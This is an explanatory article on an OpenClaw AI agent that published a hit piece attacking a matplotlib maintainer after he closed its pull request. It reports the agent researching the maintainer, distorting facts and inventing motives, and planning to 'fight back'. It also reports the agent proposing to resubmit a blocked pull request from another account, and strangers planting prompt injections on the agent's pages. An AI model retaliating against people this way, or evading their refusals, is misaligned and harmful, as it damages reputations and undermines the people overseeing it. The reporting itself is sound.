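# The AI agent that publicly attacked a matplotlib maintainer after its pull request was rejected

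## What are matplotlib, OpenClaw and an agent that submits code?

On 11 February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking the character of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run matplotlib, popular free software for drawing charts. Shambaugh had just rejected a small change the agent had proposed to matplotlib's code. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) running in a loop with tools, so it can post messages or change code without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person who sets it up, gives it accounts and instructions, and can stop it. MJ Rathbun's operator has stayed anonymous. MJ Rathbun ran on a free program called OpenClaw and used the account name crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the website where matplotlib and many other projects keep their code.

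Shambaugh described the episode a day later in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). He knew of no earlier case, outside a laboratory test, in which an AI had attacked someone's reputation to try to get its way.

### Matplotlib and its volunteers

Matplotlib is a library, or collection of ready-made code, for the programming language Python. It lets a scientist turn a table of measurements into a graph with a few lines of code instead of writing the drawing routines from scratch. John D. Hunter wrote the original version, released in 2003. The astronomers who made the first image of a black hole used it for their figures, and other popular data tools use it to draw their charts. Shambaugh put its downloads at about 130 million a month. Many of those are presumably machines reinstalling the software automatically, since a grant page, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Matplotlib*,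 says it has over a million users. The same page says the library's maintainers have mostly been volunteers, and argues that the project has grown so large that it now needs some paid maintainers as well.

Matplotlib's code is open source, so anyone may read it, copy it and change the copy. Only a small group of core developers can change the official version, and everybody else proposes changes through a pull request. Under matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, a contributor makes a personal copy of the code, edits it, and submits the edits with an explanation of why the change is necessary and what problem it solves. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, then reads the proposal, asks questions or requests corrections, and either merges the change into the official code or closes the request. Maintainers routinely close requests to decline a change, and may also do so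 because somebody else is already working on the same thing.

Contributors find things to work on in the project's issue tracker, a public list of bugs and requested features. Matplotlib's developers label some entries "good first issue". These are well-documented tasks that a newcomer can manage without knowing the library's internals. At the time, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* suggested that beginners ask themselves whether they could submit a solution within a week or two. A later edition explains that the tasks are not urgent and that the developers offer them in the hope that newcomers will stay and become part of the project. An experienced maintainer could often fix such an issue faster than they could coach a newcomer through it, so much of the benefit comes later, if the newcomer becomes a regular contributor. MJ Rathbun's pull request addressed an issue with this label, about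 a minor speed improvement.

Reviewing is slow because the reviewer has to redo much of the author's thinking. The reviewer must check whether the change does what its author intended, whether it breaks another part of the library, and whether anyone will be able to maintain it in five years. An older edition of Matplotlib's *Pull request guidelines* called for at least two core developers to review every code change, although one reviewer was enough for documentation. In a 2019 thread on the Matplotlib-devel mailing list, *Proposal to amend the PR merge rules*, one participant argued that the project's total reviewing rate was finite and unpredictable because nobody in an open-source project has a duty to do anything. Another guessed that many changes were merged after exactly two people had looked at them and no other reviewer had even skimmed them.

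Language models strain this arrangement because they make code very easy to write, while a person still has to read it. The Shamblog describes maintainers struggling to keep up with a surge of low-quality contributions. At first these came from people pasting in a chatbot's output. Shambaugh wrote that in the weeks before the attack post, matplotlib's maintainers had begun to see agents that seemed to act with no person involved. The project required any new code to have a human behind it who could demonstrate an understanding of the change.

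### How an OpenClaw agent works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It keeps nothing between conversations and does nothing until someone sends it a message. OpenClaw is a program built around a model to make up for each of these limits.

OpenClaw runs a language model in a loop. It sends the model text containing standing instructions, recent messages and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool. OpenClaw carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which may then request another tool. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A single sentence from a person can lead to dozens of actions.

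What the agent can do therefore depends on its tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI software, asked his own OpenClaw agent to list its tools and posted a screenshot of the answer (Willison, 2026, *4 posts tagged “openclaw”*). The agent could read, write and edit files, search the web, fetch pages, and open sites and click on things in a browser. It could also run shell commands, the typed instructions programmers use to operate a computer directly.

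For an agent that contributes code, the shell is the important one. GitHub's command-line program lets a user copy a project, open a pull request or answer a comment by typing a line of text. An agent with a shell, that program and the login to a GitHub account can do nearly everything on the site that a human account holder can. This includes publishing, because GitHub can also serve the files in an account as a public website. MJ Rathbun's blog had the kind of address GitHub gives these sites. The agent needed no extra tools to publish posts about people, because the commands that upload a code change can also upload a blog post.

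OpenClaw has a scheduler that lets an agent act when nobody has spoken to it. According to the documentation page *Heartbeat*, the software by default sends the model a message every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The standard message is an instruction to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, if the operator has made one, and to send a fixed reply if nothing needs attention. If the file is empty, OpenClaw skips the run to save money, but if there is no file, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. OpenClaw's documented default is also to send no report of these runs to the operator's chat app, though that default may not go back as far as February.

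For more exact timing, the operator can use cron jobs, which are tasks that OpenClaw stores and starts at set times. A cron job could, for example, tell the agent to "look for replies to your pull requests every hour". OpenClaw's *Automation* explains that the developers have since made the heartbeat part of this scheduler. The agent still keeps working through the operator's schedule until someone changes the settings or turns the program off.

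### Memory and SOUL.md

The model itself learns nothing from one day to the next, so an agent that seems to remember yesterday's quarrel has just read a note about it. OpenClaw keeps the agent's memory in ordinary text files in a folder on the operator's machine, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes each of them. AGENTS.md holds operating rules and priorities, and USER.md holds facts about the operator. A daily log has one file per date, and the documentation recommends that the agent read today's and yesterday's at the start of a session. MEMORY.md is for things worth keeping longer.

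SOUL.md describes the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and OpenClaw gives the model its text at the start of every session. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that has run several of these agents, describes the whole set of files as a way to give a model a lasting identity and memory without writing either into the program. Two agents can therefore run the same software on the same model and still behave quite differently, because their operators have given them different written instructions.

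New users start from a standard text, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*. It opens by telling the model that it is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". It encourages the model to have opinions, to disagree, and to look for an answer before asking the operator. The current wording also tells the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, and what looks like an older version has a similar line about asking when in doubt before doing anything external. A model will usually follow these instructions, but they are only text in a prompt and do not block a tool. An operator can also delete any of them, and MJ Rathbun had its own SOUL.md.

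The agent can also edit SOUL.md, because it has a tool for writing files. The template ends with "This file is yours to evolve" and asks only that the agent tell the user about any change. The developers plainly regard this as part of the appeal. Their guide to the file includes a message that users can paste in to have the agent rewrite SOUL.md with stronger opinions, permission to swear and no rule that could appear in an employee handbook. They also warn that an agent working in public needs a tone that suits the setting. Through these edits, an agent's personality can drift away from anything its operator wrote, and an operator who does not reread the file may not notice.

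A comment that an agent posts after a scheduled message looks the same on GitHub as one that its operator dictated word for word. The records that would distinguish them, including the session transcripts, are on the operator's computer.

### The spread of OpenClaw, and Moltbook

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's version history. It was Warelay on 24 November 2025, CLAWDIS from 3 December, Clawdbot from early January 2026, Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January. "Clawd" was a pun on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, whose lawyers asked for a change. Steinberger then dropped "Moltbot" because he found it awkward to say. The project kept its lobster theme through every change, so Willison took the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on crabby-rathbun's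 profile as a hint about the software behind the account. Shambaugh wrote on 12 February that OpenClaw had come out two weeks earlier, which was true of the name, but the program was by then eleven weeks old.

Most of its growth came in those last weeks. In the post announcing the final name, OpenClaw reported two million visitors in a single week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a public bookmark. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars. Stars measure interest rather than use, and there is no reliable count of active agents because people run the program at home. Shambaugh estimated that the software had reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

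Part of the excitement was about Moltbook, a discussion forum where AI agents post and comment and people are only supposed to read. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and most of the agents there ran on OpenClaw. Their talk of consciousness and rebellion drew wide attention, but reporters soon found that humans had prompted or written many of the most striking posts. Willison told *The New York Times* that most of the content was "complete slop".

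### Why no company can switch these agents off

OpenClaw runs on a laptop or rented server that the operator controls, which fits the slogan in Steinberger's announcement, "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The company that runs an ordinary chatbot can suspend a user or shut the service down, but no one has that central control over OpenClaw. Its license lets anyone copy and alter it, so if the developers took it down, the copies already installed would still work.

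The language model is the only part that usually comes from a company. OpenClaw's documentation lists about fifty providers, some of them only for speech or images. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. A provider that noticed an agent misbehaving could close the operator's account, but the operator could then switch to another provider and restart the agent with its files intact. Several entries are for models that run on the operator's own hardware, so no outside company handles the agent's requests.

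Shambaugh concluded that no central actor can shut these agents down, and he was right about OpenClaw agents as a class. A single agent is easier to hinder, because GitHub can suspend the account it posts from and a provider can at least interrupt it. But either company would first have to notice the problem and trace it to the right account, and neither has access to the program itself. The operator can stop the agent at any time by closing the program.

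## What happened between the pull request and the agent's shutdown?

MJ Rathbun opened pull request 31132 on Tuesday 10 February 2026 in response to issue 31130. Shambaugh had written the issue after noticing that matplotlib would run slightly faster if it called a different function in NumPy, the library that handles its arrays of numbers. He explained on The Shamblog that writing up the problem and measuring the gain took him longer than fixing it would have. He wrote it up anyway because he meant it as a good first issue.

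The agent first used a script to replace all 52 uses of the slow function across 20 files, according to MJ Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog dated 10 February. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost immediately, because the replacement code breaks when joining a single column of numbers to a whole table. The agent cut the change down to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. The final version seems to have changed only three files, the number given in both the agent's later account and Fuqua's *The Agentic Smack-Down*, a commentary on the GitHub thread. The 10 February post contains nothing hostile. It draws lessons about testing code before uploading it and ends with plans to wait for a review and look for more good first issues.

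Shambaugh checked the contributor's profile and found a website where the account described itself as an OpenClaw agent. The account's name was a joke about crustaceans, and a reader of The Shamblog traced its profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun (1860–1943), an American zoologist who specialized in crabs and their relatives. Shambaugh closed the request, which he considered routine. In a short comment, he cited the website and the earlier discussion under the issue, and explained that "this issue is intended for human contributors". He did not comment on the code.

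### The attack post

The agent left a detailed log of what it did next in MJ Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a post dated 11 February. Under the note "Research the target", it used GitHub's command-line program to fetch Shambaugh's public profile and search for his past submissions to matplotlib. It found at least seven accepted pull requests in which he had made the library faster. One had brought a 25% speedup. The agent put the speedup from its own pull request at 36% (from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second) and based its charge of hypocrisy on that comparison. It then wrote the attack post, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and uploaded it to its blog.

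The log is incomplete. According to The Shamblog, the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about Shambaugh and used what it found in the post. *Two Hours of War* lists only the GitHub searches.

Finally, the agent commented on the closed pull request. The comment, which Willison copied in full, linked to what it called a detailed response to Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior" and ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent got the link wrong the first time, so it deleted the comment and posted it again, which may be why Fuqua counted two comments linking to the attack post.

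Retellings of the case put the gap between the closing of the pull request and the attack post at anywhere from half an hour to two hours. The longer figure probably comes from the title of the agent's log. But the two hours in that log start when the agent submitted its code, so they include the time the request waited for Shambaugh. If the agent's figure is right, the gap was shorter than two hours, and half an hour is possible. In a 9 March interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the attack post took up "one or two hours" of the agent's activity, which is a different measure from the gap.

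The agent's figure may be wrong, because a language model's only source for the time is the timestamps it is shown. The blog can't be used to check the figure, since both posts list midnight as their publication time. GitHub's record of the account's activity gives a looser but more reliable limit. Shambaugh plotted this record for The Shamblog and found that the attack post came 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that started on Tuesday evening. The pull request was part of the same stretch, so the agent published the attack at most about eight hours after it submitted the code.

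This record probably also explains why news reports disagree about the day. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) dates Shambaugh's closing of the request to Tuesday, while Mossdorf's *WTF*, for the German technology site heise, dates it to Wednesday. If he closed it shortly before the attack post, the date depends on the reader's time zone, because Tuesday evening in one zone is early Wednesday morning in a zone eight hours ahead.

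### The four "lessons"

*Two Hours of War* has the layout of an ordinary progress report, with headings for the work done, the obstacles met and the next steps. The attack appears under "Counterattack", after the speed measurements. The agent then listed four things it had learned:

1. Gatekeeping is real, and some contributors will block AI submissions whatever their technical merit.
2. Research is "weaponizable", because a contributor's history can serve to show hypocrisy.
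3. Public records matter, because a blog post permanently documents bad behavior.
4. "Fight back", and do not accept discrimination quietly.

The report lists only technical obstacles: the shell could not find GitHub's program, the first link was broken, and the agent had been unsure which of two folders its blog used. It does not discuss whether publishing the post was a mistake. The next steps were to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", to consider appealing to the other maintainers, to keep contributing, and to document future incidents as a case for "AI contributor rights".

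That reads like a plan for a longer campaign, and it is the most worrying text the agent produced that day. It is hard to know how seriously to take it, because the lessons would have lasted only if the agent had saved them to its memory files, and the operator has not released the agent's daily logs. The agent next apologized.

### The maintainers' replies and the apology

According to The Register, the first maintainer to react was Jody Klymak, who wrote, "Oooh. AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." It was left to one of Klymak's colleagues, Tim Hoffmann, to explain the decision. According to Fuqua's summary, he told the agent that it didn't need the practice that good first issues give newcomers. He also raised the burden on reviewers, writing, "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." He referred the agent to matplotlib's rule that a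 person must take responsibility for any new code. The rule does not forbid the use of AI tools.

Shambaugh then wrote a long reply to the agent. He said that people and AI agents were still working out how to deal with one another, and added, "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same." But he called the post "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed" and said that the project's code of conduct applied to every contributor.

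Hoffmann and Shambaugh knew they were writing to software but answered much as they might have answered a rude newcomer. Their replies may have done some good, since the agent's tone changed completely afterward.

On Wednesday, according to The Register, the agent published an apology titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". It began "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer" and acknowledged a breach of the code of conduct. The agent promised to read projects' guidelines more carefully before contributing and to comment on the work rather than the people. Mossdorf dates the apology to a day after the attack post, a difference that may again be due to time zones. The Register noted that outsiders could not tell whether the agent or its operator had written the apology. The attack post stayed online afterwards, according to The Shamblog.

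By then the argument had attracted a large audience, and the maintainers locked the thread, as NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reported. They also reexamined the proposed speedup and decided it was not worth having, regardless of who wrote it, because it was fragile and varied from one machine to another.

### The week after the apology

Shambaugh published his first account on Thursday 12 February, at 16:22 Universal Time. He had begun drafting it the day the attack post appeared, because he wanted his version online before the agent's became established in search results. He also asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if necessary, so they could work out together what had gone wrong.

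No one replied for several days. Meanwhile, the story spread widely, and the news site Ars Technica withdrew an article about it that contained invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story becoming popular on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh thought opportunists with no connection to the agent were most likely responsible.

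MJ Rathbun kept working. On 12 February Willison described it as "still running riot across a whole set of open source projects" and blogging as it went. Readers of the blog quoted a progress report in which the agent listed a blocked pull request to PySCF, a quantum chemistry package, among its obstacles. It proposed closing the request and reopening it "from a different account". Another post pleaded to be judged "by what I create, not by what I am". The agent had apologized and stopped attacking Shambaugh, but it evidently still treated a maintainer's refusal as something to get around.

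By now, strangers were trying to interfere with the agent. Readers commenting on The Shamblog reported that people had filled its GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. One also reported many attempts at prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a model may mistake for instructions. So the agent's behavior in these later days is poor evidence of how it would have acted if left alone.

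The agent's unbroken stretch of activity ended on the morning of Friday 13 February, but it was still trying to submit code to various projects when Shambaugh published his third post the following week. Nobody had yet claimed it. It had also left a confused comment on its own website's repository, saying that after the quarrel with matplotlib it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing".

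### The operator's statement and the shutdown

About 17 February, six days after the attack post, the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. In it, the operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. The operator also released what they said was the agent's SOUL.md. The Shamblog noted that the operator did not explain why they had kept the agent running for those six days.

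One more post, "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", appeared under the agent's name and gave further details of its configuration. The copy of SOUL.md in the post matched the operator's except that the last several lines were missing. The post's comments on the file included the lines "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The post's title suggests that a shutdown was already planned, though either the agent or the operator could have chosen the title.

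Shambaugh had asked the operator to turn the agent off. In his fourth post, he reported that crabby-rathbun had been inactive on GitHub "as of yesterday". That post was online by 20 February, when Schneier (2026) added a link to it in *Malicious AI*, so the agent must have stopped between about 17 and 19 February. It had kept working for roughly a week after the attack.

The evidence did not support the word "Deleted" in the title of Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), published on 21 February. Shambaugh had reported only that the account had gone quiet, and he had asked GitHub to keep it so that the public could still inspect what had happened.

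Accounts also differ on whether the attack post stayed online. The Register reported within days that someone had taken it down, though the file was still visible in the site's version history. Mossdorf, writing after Shambaugh's second post, found the page still accessible, and Shambaugh took its staying up as evidence that no operator was paying attention. The post may have disappeared for a while and come back. But it seems at least as likely that a dead link made it look deleted, because the agent had stored the post in two folders and had already given out one address that did not work.

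The virtual machine matters more than either of these because, if it still exists, it may hold the session transcripts and earlier versions of SOUL.md. The operator said the agent ran on this simulated computer, which was isolated from their personal files. Shambaugh's account does not say whether the operator erased it, kept it or used it for something else.

### From March to December 2026

Shambaugh's March interview with Weiss, for an actuarial magazine, appears to be the last substantial statement from anyone directly involved. By then the agent was off and its operator was still anonymous. Weiss asked whether the operator could simply have told the agent to stop being a jerk. Shambaugh doubted that this was a real alternative to shutting it down. He reasoned that an agent with a different core personality would be a different entity, so rewriting it would amount to shutting down one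 agent and starting another.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near-harms involving AI, has since listed the case as Incident 1373. Willison updated his note to say that the operator had contacted Shambaugh. No new facts about the episode itself seem to have come out between the interview and December 2026. No one has publicly identified the operator or published the agent's private logs.

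## Were the agent's accusations true, and did readers believe them?

In an attack post of about 1,100 words, MJ Rathbun argued that its code was sound, that Shambaugh had rejected it only because an AI wrote it, that he was a hypocrite because matplotlib had accepted a smaller speedup from him, and that he had acted out of insecurity. The code did work. The other charges are much weaker, and the claim about insecurity is a guess about a stranger's state of mind.

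### Was the code sound?

The agent insisted that Shambaugh had not closed the pull request "because the code was bad". This is accurate about his reasons, since his closing comment did not discuss the code. Whether the code was good is harder to determine.

The change swapped one NumPy function for a pair of others. A NumPy array can be a plain list of numbers (a 1D array) or a table with rows and columns (a 2D array). The function np.column_stack sets lists side by side as columns, which is useful in a plotting library for pairing x coordinates with y coordinates. The replacement, np.vstack().T, first lays the lists on top of each other as rows and then flips the table so that rows become columns. With two lists, both methods give the same table:

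```
a = [1, 2, 3]      b = [4, 5, 6]

np.column_stack([a, b])      np.vstack([a, b]).T
[[1, 4],                     [[1, 4],
 [2, 5],                      [2, 5],
 [3, 6]]                      [3, 6]]
```

The original function interleaves the two lists in memory. The replacement is faster because np.vstack copies each list in one piece and the flip only changes the order in which NumPy reads the result.

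With tables the two methods come apart. As NumPy's documentation explains, np.column_stack leaves 2D arrays as they are and joins them side by side. The replacement turns each table on its side as well:

```
A = [[1, 2],       B = [[5, 6],
     [3, 4]]            [7, 8]]

np.column_stack([A, B])      np.vstack([A, B]).T
[[1, 2, 5, 6],               [[1, 3, 5, 7],
 [3, 4, 7, 8]]                [2, 4, 6, 8]]
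```

Both results have two rows and four columns, so the program would keep running without an error, but half of the numbers would be in the wrong places. If each table had three rows and two columns, the original function would return three rows and four columns, while the replacement would return two rows and six columns.

MJ Rathbun's post of 10 February gives a replacement for each combination of lists and tables, but the one it gives for two tables, np.vstack().T, is wrong. The agent made the same mistake in the pull request, for 2D arrays of equal shape. It had worked out these rules after its first attempt, a script that replaced 52 uses in 20 files, failed the automated build. That failure was easy to catch because the script had tried to stack a table of 19 rows and three columns on a list of 19 numbers, which raises an error in NumPy. Using np.vstack().T on two square tables would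 raise no error, and a test would fail only if it checked the values.

The agent's explanation of when the swap is safe was partly false, but the code was sound because the three places the agent edited in the final version all used 1D arrays.

The speed claim was accurate too. In the test the agent cited, the time for one call fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds (millionths of a second), a 36% reduction that would let a computer make about 57% more calls in the same time. But the change saves only 7.45 microseconds per call, so a program would need about 134,000 calls to save one second.

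After the maintainers dropped the idea as too fragile and too dependent on the machine, Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that the code "wouldn't have been merged anyway". The agent's work was not at fault, since it had made the change Shambaugh requested in his issue, but that change turned out not to be worth having.

### Did only the author's identity count against it?

The agent wrote that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". This was partly true, since he closed the request because the contributor was an AI agent, and he said so. But his two reasons concerned the task and the project's rules, and the agent presented them as personal prejudice.

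Shambaugh had set the task aside for newcomers, and he wrote on The Shamblog that the effort of teaching them is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". MJ Rathbun did draw lessons from its first pull request and publish them, but at best they went into a text file, and one of them, the rule about tables, was false.

The project's written rule on AI is harder to determine because the maintainers have changed it several times. In the contributing guide for version 3.10.1, Matplotlib only advised people to be wary of posting a language model's output as comments. Anyone who used AI as an aid had to understand the changes and be able to explain why they were correct. In a later edition, also from before the incident, Matplotlib told people not to post such comments at all and reserved the right to reject low-value AI contributions, though neither edition mentions agents.

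The ban on agents first appears in an email of 23 February 2026, twelve days after the attack post, in which Golin (2026) proposed that NuttX, an open-source operating system, adopt matplotlib's policy almost word for word. His copy has an extra paragraph that makes it "strictly forbidden to post AI generated content to issues or PRs" through bots or agents. The matplotlib maintainers had therefore added the ban by that date, but they could have done so before or after the attack. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, a comparison of AI policies at six open-source organizations, write that Shambaugh closed the request under a "standing prohibition" on autonomous agents. They may be right, but they also write that they could not trace how matplotlib's policy developed, so their phrase does not establish when the ban was added.

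The guide's current wording is newer than the incident. The guide now lists "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project" as unacceptable, and Matplotlib warns under good first issues that "pull requests that are AI generated will be closed". The section on AI differs throughout from the text that Golin copied, so the maintainers must have rewritten it after 23 February, perhaps for version 3.11.0, which Matplotlib (2026) released on 11 June. Anyone who quotes today's guide against MJ Rathbun is applying a rule that did not exist in that form at the time. The older passage on good first issues began "While any contributions are welcome" and described the tasks as suited to new contributors, but did not reserve the tasks for them.

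The agent probably broke the rules that did exist. The older rule was written for a person who uses AI as an aid and can answer for the result, and no such person had come forward with this pull request. Even under a generous reading that lets the agent answer for itself, the agent fell short, because it could not correctly explain when its change was safe. Nobody had noticed that when Shambaugh closed the request, so it can't have been his reason. The agent also had better notice than the guide alone gave. Shambaugh pointed out in the thread that the comments under the issue would have shown it why the project was not accepting AI contributions there.

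The agent added that he "hid comments from other bots on the issue". If he did, he was enforcing the guide's existing rule against posting AI output as comments.

### Hypocrisy and insecurity

The facts under the hypocrisy charge are mostly true. Shambaugh's colleagues had accepted his 25% speedup, and the agent's change promised 36%.

But Shambaugh had measured the 36% himself for his issue before the agent arrived, so the agent was comparing two of Shambaugh's own findings. His issue also reported a second test, in which an extra step took up part of the time and the saving was 24%, slightly below the figure the agent held against him. In any case, a percentage saved on one function call means little unless we know how much of a program's work that call does.

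More fundamentally, Shambaugh was not a hypocrite, because he had followed the rules he applied to others. The maintainers wanted a person who understood each change to take responsibility for it, and he could do that for his own speedups. They also wanted easy tasks left for newcomers, and he had left this one alone even though fixing it himself would have been quicker.

The agent had no facts to support its charge that Shambaugh was insecure. It invented a thought for him: "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" It introduced this passage with "Here's what I think actually happened", which marks it as opinion, but a few lines later it wrote without qualification, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." (Whether such guesses can be defamatory is covered in the discussion of the law.) The agent also used personal information it had found about him online to argue that he was "better than this",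 which sounds friendlier but still assumes a bad motive.

Some evidence counts against the agent's account of Shambaugh's motives. According to The Shamblog, he had been trying out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on his own computer. Hoffmann, who had no speedup of his own in the comparison, defended the closure on the same grounds. This doesn't prove what Shambaugh felt, and a programmer can use coding agents every day and still worry about being replaced by them. But the agent gave no reason to prefer its account to the more ordinary explanation that a maintainer saw a kind of request the project did not take and closed it.

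Shambaugh also complained on The Shamblog that the agent had "presented hallucinated details as truth", though he gave no examples in that passage. Most of the errors that can be checked are distortions. The agent treated matplotlib's policy as Shambaugh's personal whim and used his own benchmark as evidence against him.

### "Judge the code, not the coder"

The slogan in the agent's comment, which Willison copied, is a better argument than anything in the attack post, and accepting it doesn't require defending the attack. Code runs the same way whoever wrote it. Open-source projects have long taken work from strangers under made-up names, without asking about their age, training or motives, and review makes this safe. If a change is correct and useful, rejecting it because of its author makes the software worse for all its users, who never agreed to that.

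Another argument concerns honesty, and it seems to me the hardest to answer. Shambaugh knew that the contributor was an agent because its website said so. If a person had pasted the same three edits from a chatbot without saying so, they would probably have received a review. A rule about authorship most affects contributors who disclose what they are, and it gives the rest a reason to hide it.

A reader called John made a narrower criticism in the comments on The Shamblog. Shambaugh had described the issue as a carefully prepared way in for beginners, but then reported that the maintainers would not have merged the change. John argued that the issue would have wasted a human beginner's time too, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by rejecting the request on performance grounds. Another reader, Iori, answered that a person would at least have received feedback to learn from.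 Iori's answer is a little generous to the project, since a newcomer whose first contribution fails because the task was pointless may well not come back. But Shambaugh couldn't have done what John suggested at the time, because he had proposed the speedup himself and still thought it was worth having. To reject it on performance grounds, he would first have had to reexamine it, which would have taken the reviewing time the project was trying to save.

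The slogan fails because judging the code is the laborious part. Fuqua, building on Hoffmann's remark about the balance of effort, warns that a project which accepts agents' pull requests as fast as they arrive will overwhelm its reviewers. Maintainers need a quick way to decide which code to judge, and one way is to ask whether a person takes responsibility for it. Fuqua compares an agent that takes good first issues to a robot that turns up at a volunteer orientation and eats all the sandwiches.

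Knowing who wrote a change also helps a reviewer judge that contributor's later requests. MJ Rathbun's three edits were correct, but it had published a false rule about tables and was looking for more work of the same sort. A reviewer who looked only at the edits could have approved them without learning that its next request might be wrong. A reviewer could ask a human contributor why the swap was safe, find the error and expect the person to remember the correction.

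Shambaugh also argued in the thread that a plotting library needs human judgment because it makes pictures for human eyes. That's a good reason to keep people involved in matplotlib generally, but it applies only weakly to this pull request, since a pure speedup leaves every chart looking the same.

On balance, closing the pull request was fair, because the agent lost nothing it was entitled to and users didn't miss out on a worthwhile speedup. The argument about honesty still stands, though, and the maintainers' later changes only partly address it. Their pull request form now asks contributors whether they used AI, but it still relies on them to tell the truth.

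### How many readers took the agent's side?

Shambaugh concluded on The Shamblog that the agent's account had persuaded "large swaths" of commenters. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent.

Shambaugh's figure of a quarter is very weak evidence of what readers believed. He described no count or sample, only his impression of the comments that reached him in the first few days. He was also the person under attack, and hostile comments are easier to remember than friendly ones. Commenters are a small and opinionated share of readers, and some may not have been people. Under the same post, an OpenClaw agent called Ember took Shambaugh's side in a long comment posted by its operator.

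Siding with the agent also did not necessarily mean believing its accusations. John called the agent a victim and thought Shambaugh had handled the request badly, but he did not claim that Shambaugh was insecure. Another commenter, called ULTRON, told Shambaugh that people who fail to embrace AI will fall behind. Someone could hold either view without believing anything in the attack post, yet a tally of comments for and against the agent would count both as support.

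Shambaugh noticed that support for the agent was generally more common where someone had linked directly to its blog than where people had read his account or the full GitHub thread. He thought this was because the post was well written and because refuting an accusation takes far more work than making one. His explanation is plausible, since readers have to find out who wrote the original issue to see what is wrong with the comparison between 25% and 36%, and the attack post gives them little reason to look. But people who shared the agent's blog without the thread may already have sympathized with it, so the pattern does not show how many readers the post persuaded.

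### The Ars Technica retraction

The most widely reported falsehood about Shambaugh that week came from Ars Technica, which was on his side. On Friday 13 February, the site published an article about the attack with quotations attributed to his blog, none of which he had written. It had not contacted him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives a bland, harmless example, in which Shambaugh supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

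Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had invented some because his site blocks AI programs from reading it. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) gives a different explanation from Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter. He said he was in bed with COVID and a fever when he tried to use an experimental tool built on Claude Code to pull exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, mistook the resulting paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words, and did not check it against the original. If that is right, ChatGPT had the real text, and a minute's comparison would have caught the error.

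Ars Technica took the article down the same Friday, according to 404 Media. An editor's note appeared in its place two days later, which is the date TheWrap gives for the removal. In the note, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and said the site had apologized to Shambaugh. Edwards took full responsibility and said his co-author, Kyle Orland, was not to blame. On 27 February the site announced that it had completed its review and promised readers a guide to how it uses AI. Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed Edwards, though neither the site nor its owner, Condé Nast, answered questions about his employment.

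When Ars Technica retracted its article, it removed the whole text, and some readers took this to mean that the attack itself was in doubt. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. Even so, he wrote on The Shamblog that he saw the episode as an example of accountability working. Readers knew whom to blame, more than 1,300 comments appeared under the site's statement, and named people apologized. Nobody had yet been identified as responsible for the attack post or apologized for it.

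### What the affair cost Shambaugh

Shambaugh said the attack took up his time and worried him. He spent hours that day drafting his reply, on top of the unpaid work of writing up the issue and answering the agent. He then dealt with several reporters and a second set of false statements. The following week, he wrote on The Shamblog that his version had prevailed "for now".

He also thought he was unusually well prepared. He had removed his personal details from the companies that sell them, frozen his credit reports and been careful about what he posted under his own name. He knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had identified the contributor as one before the post appeared, so he did not have to wonder whether the angry 1,100-word post about him came from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him. Someone without that knowledge could have found the same post much more distressing.

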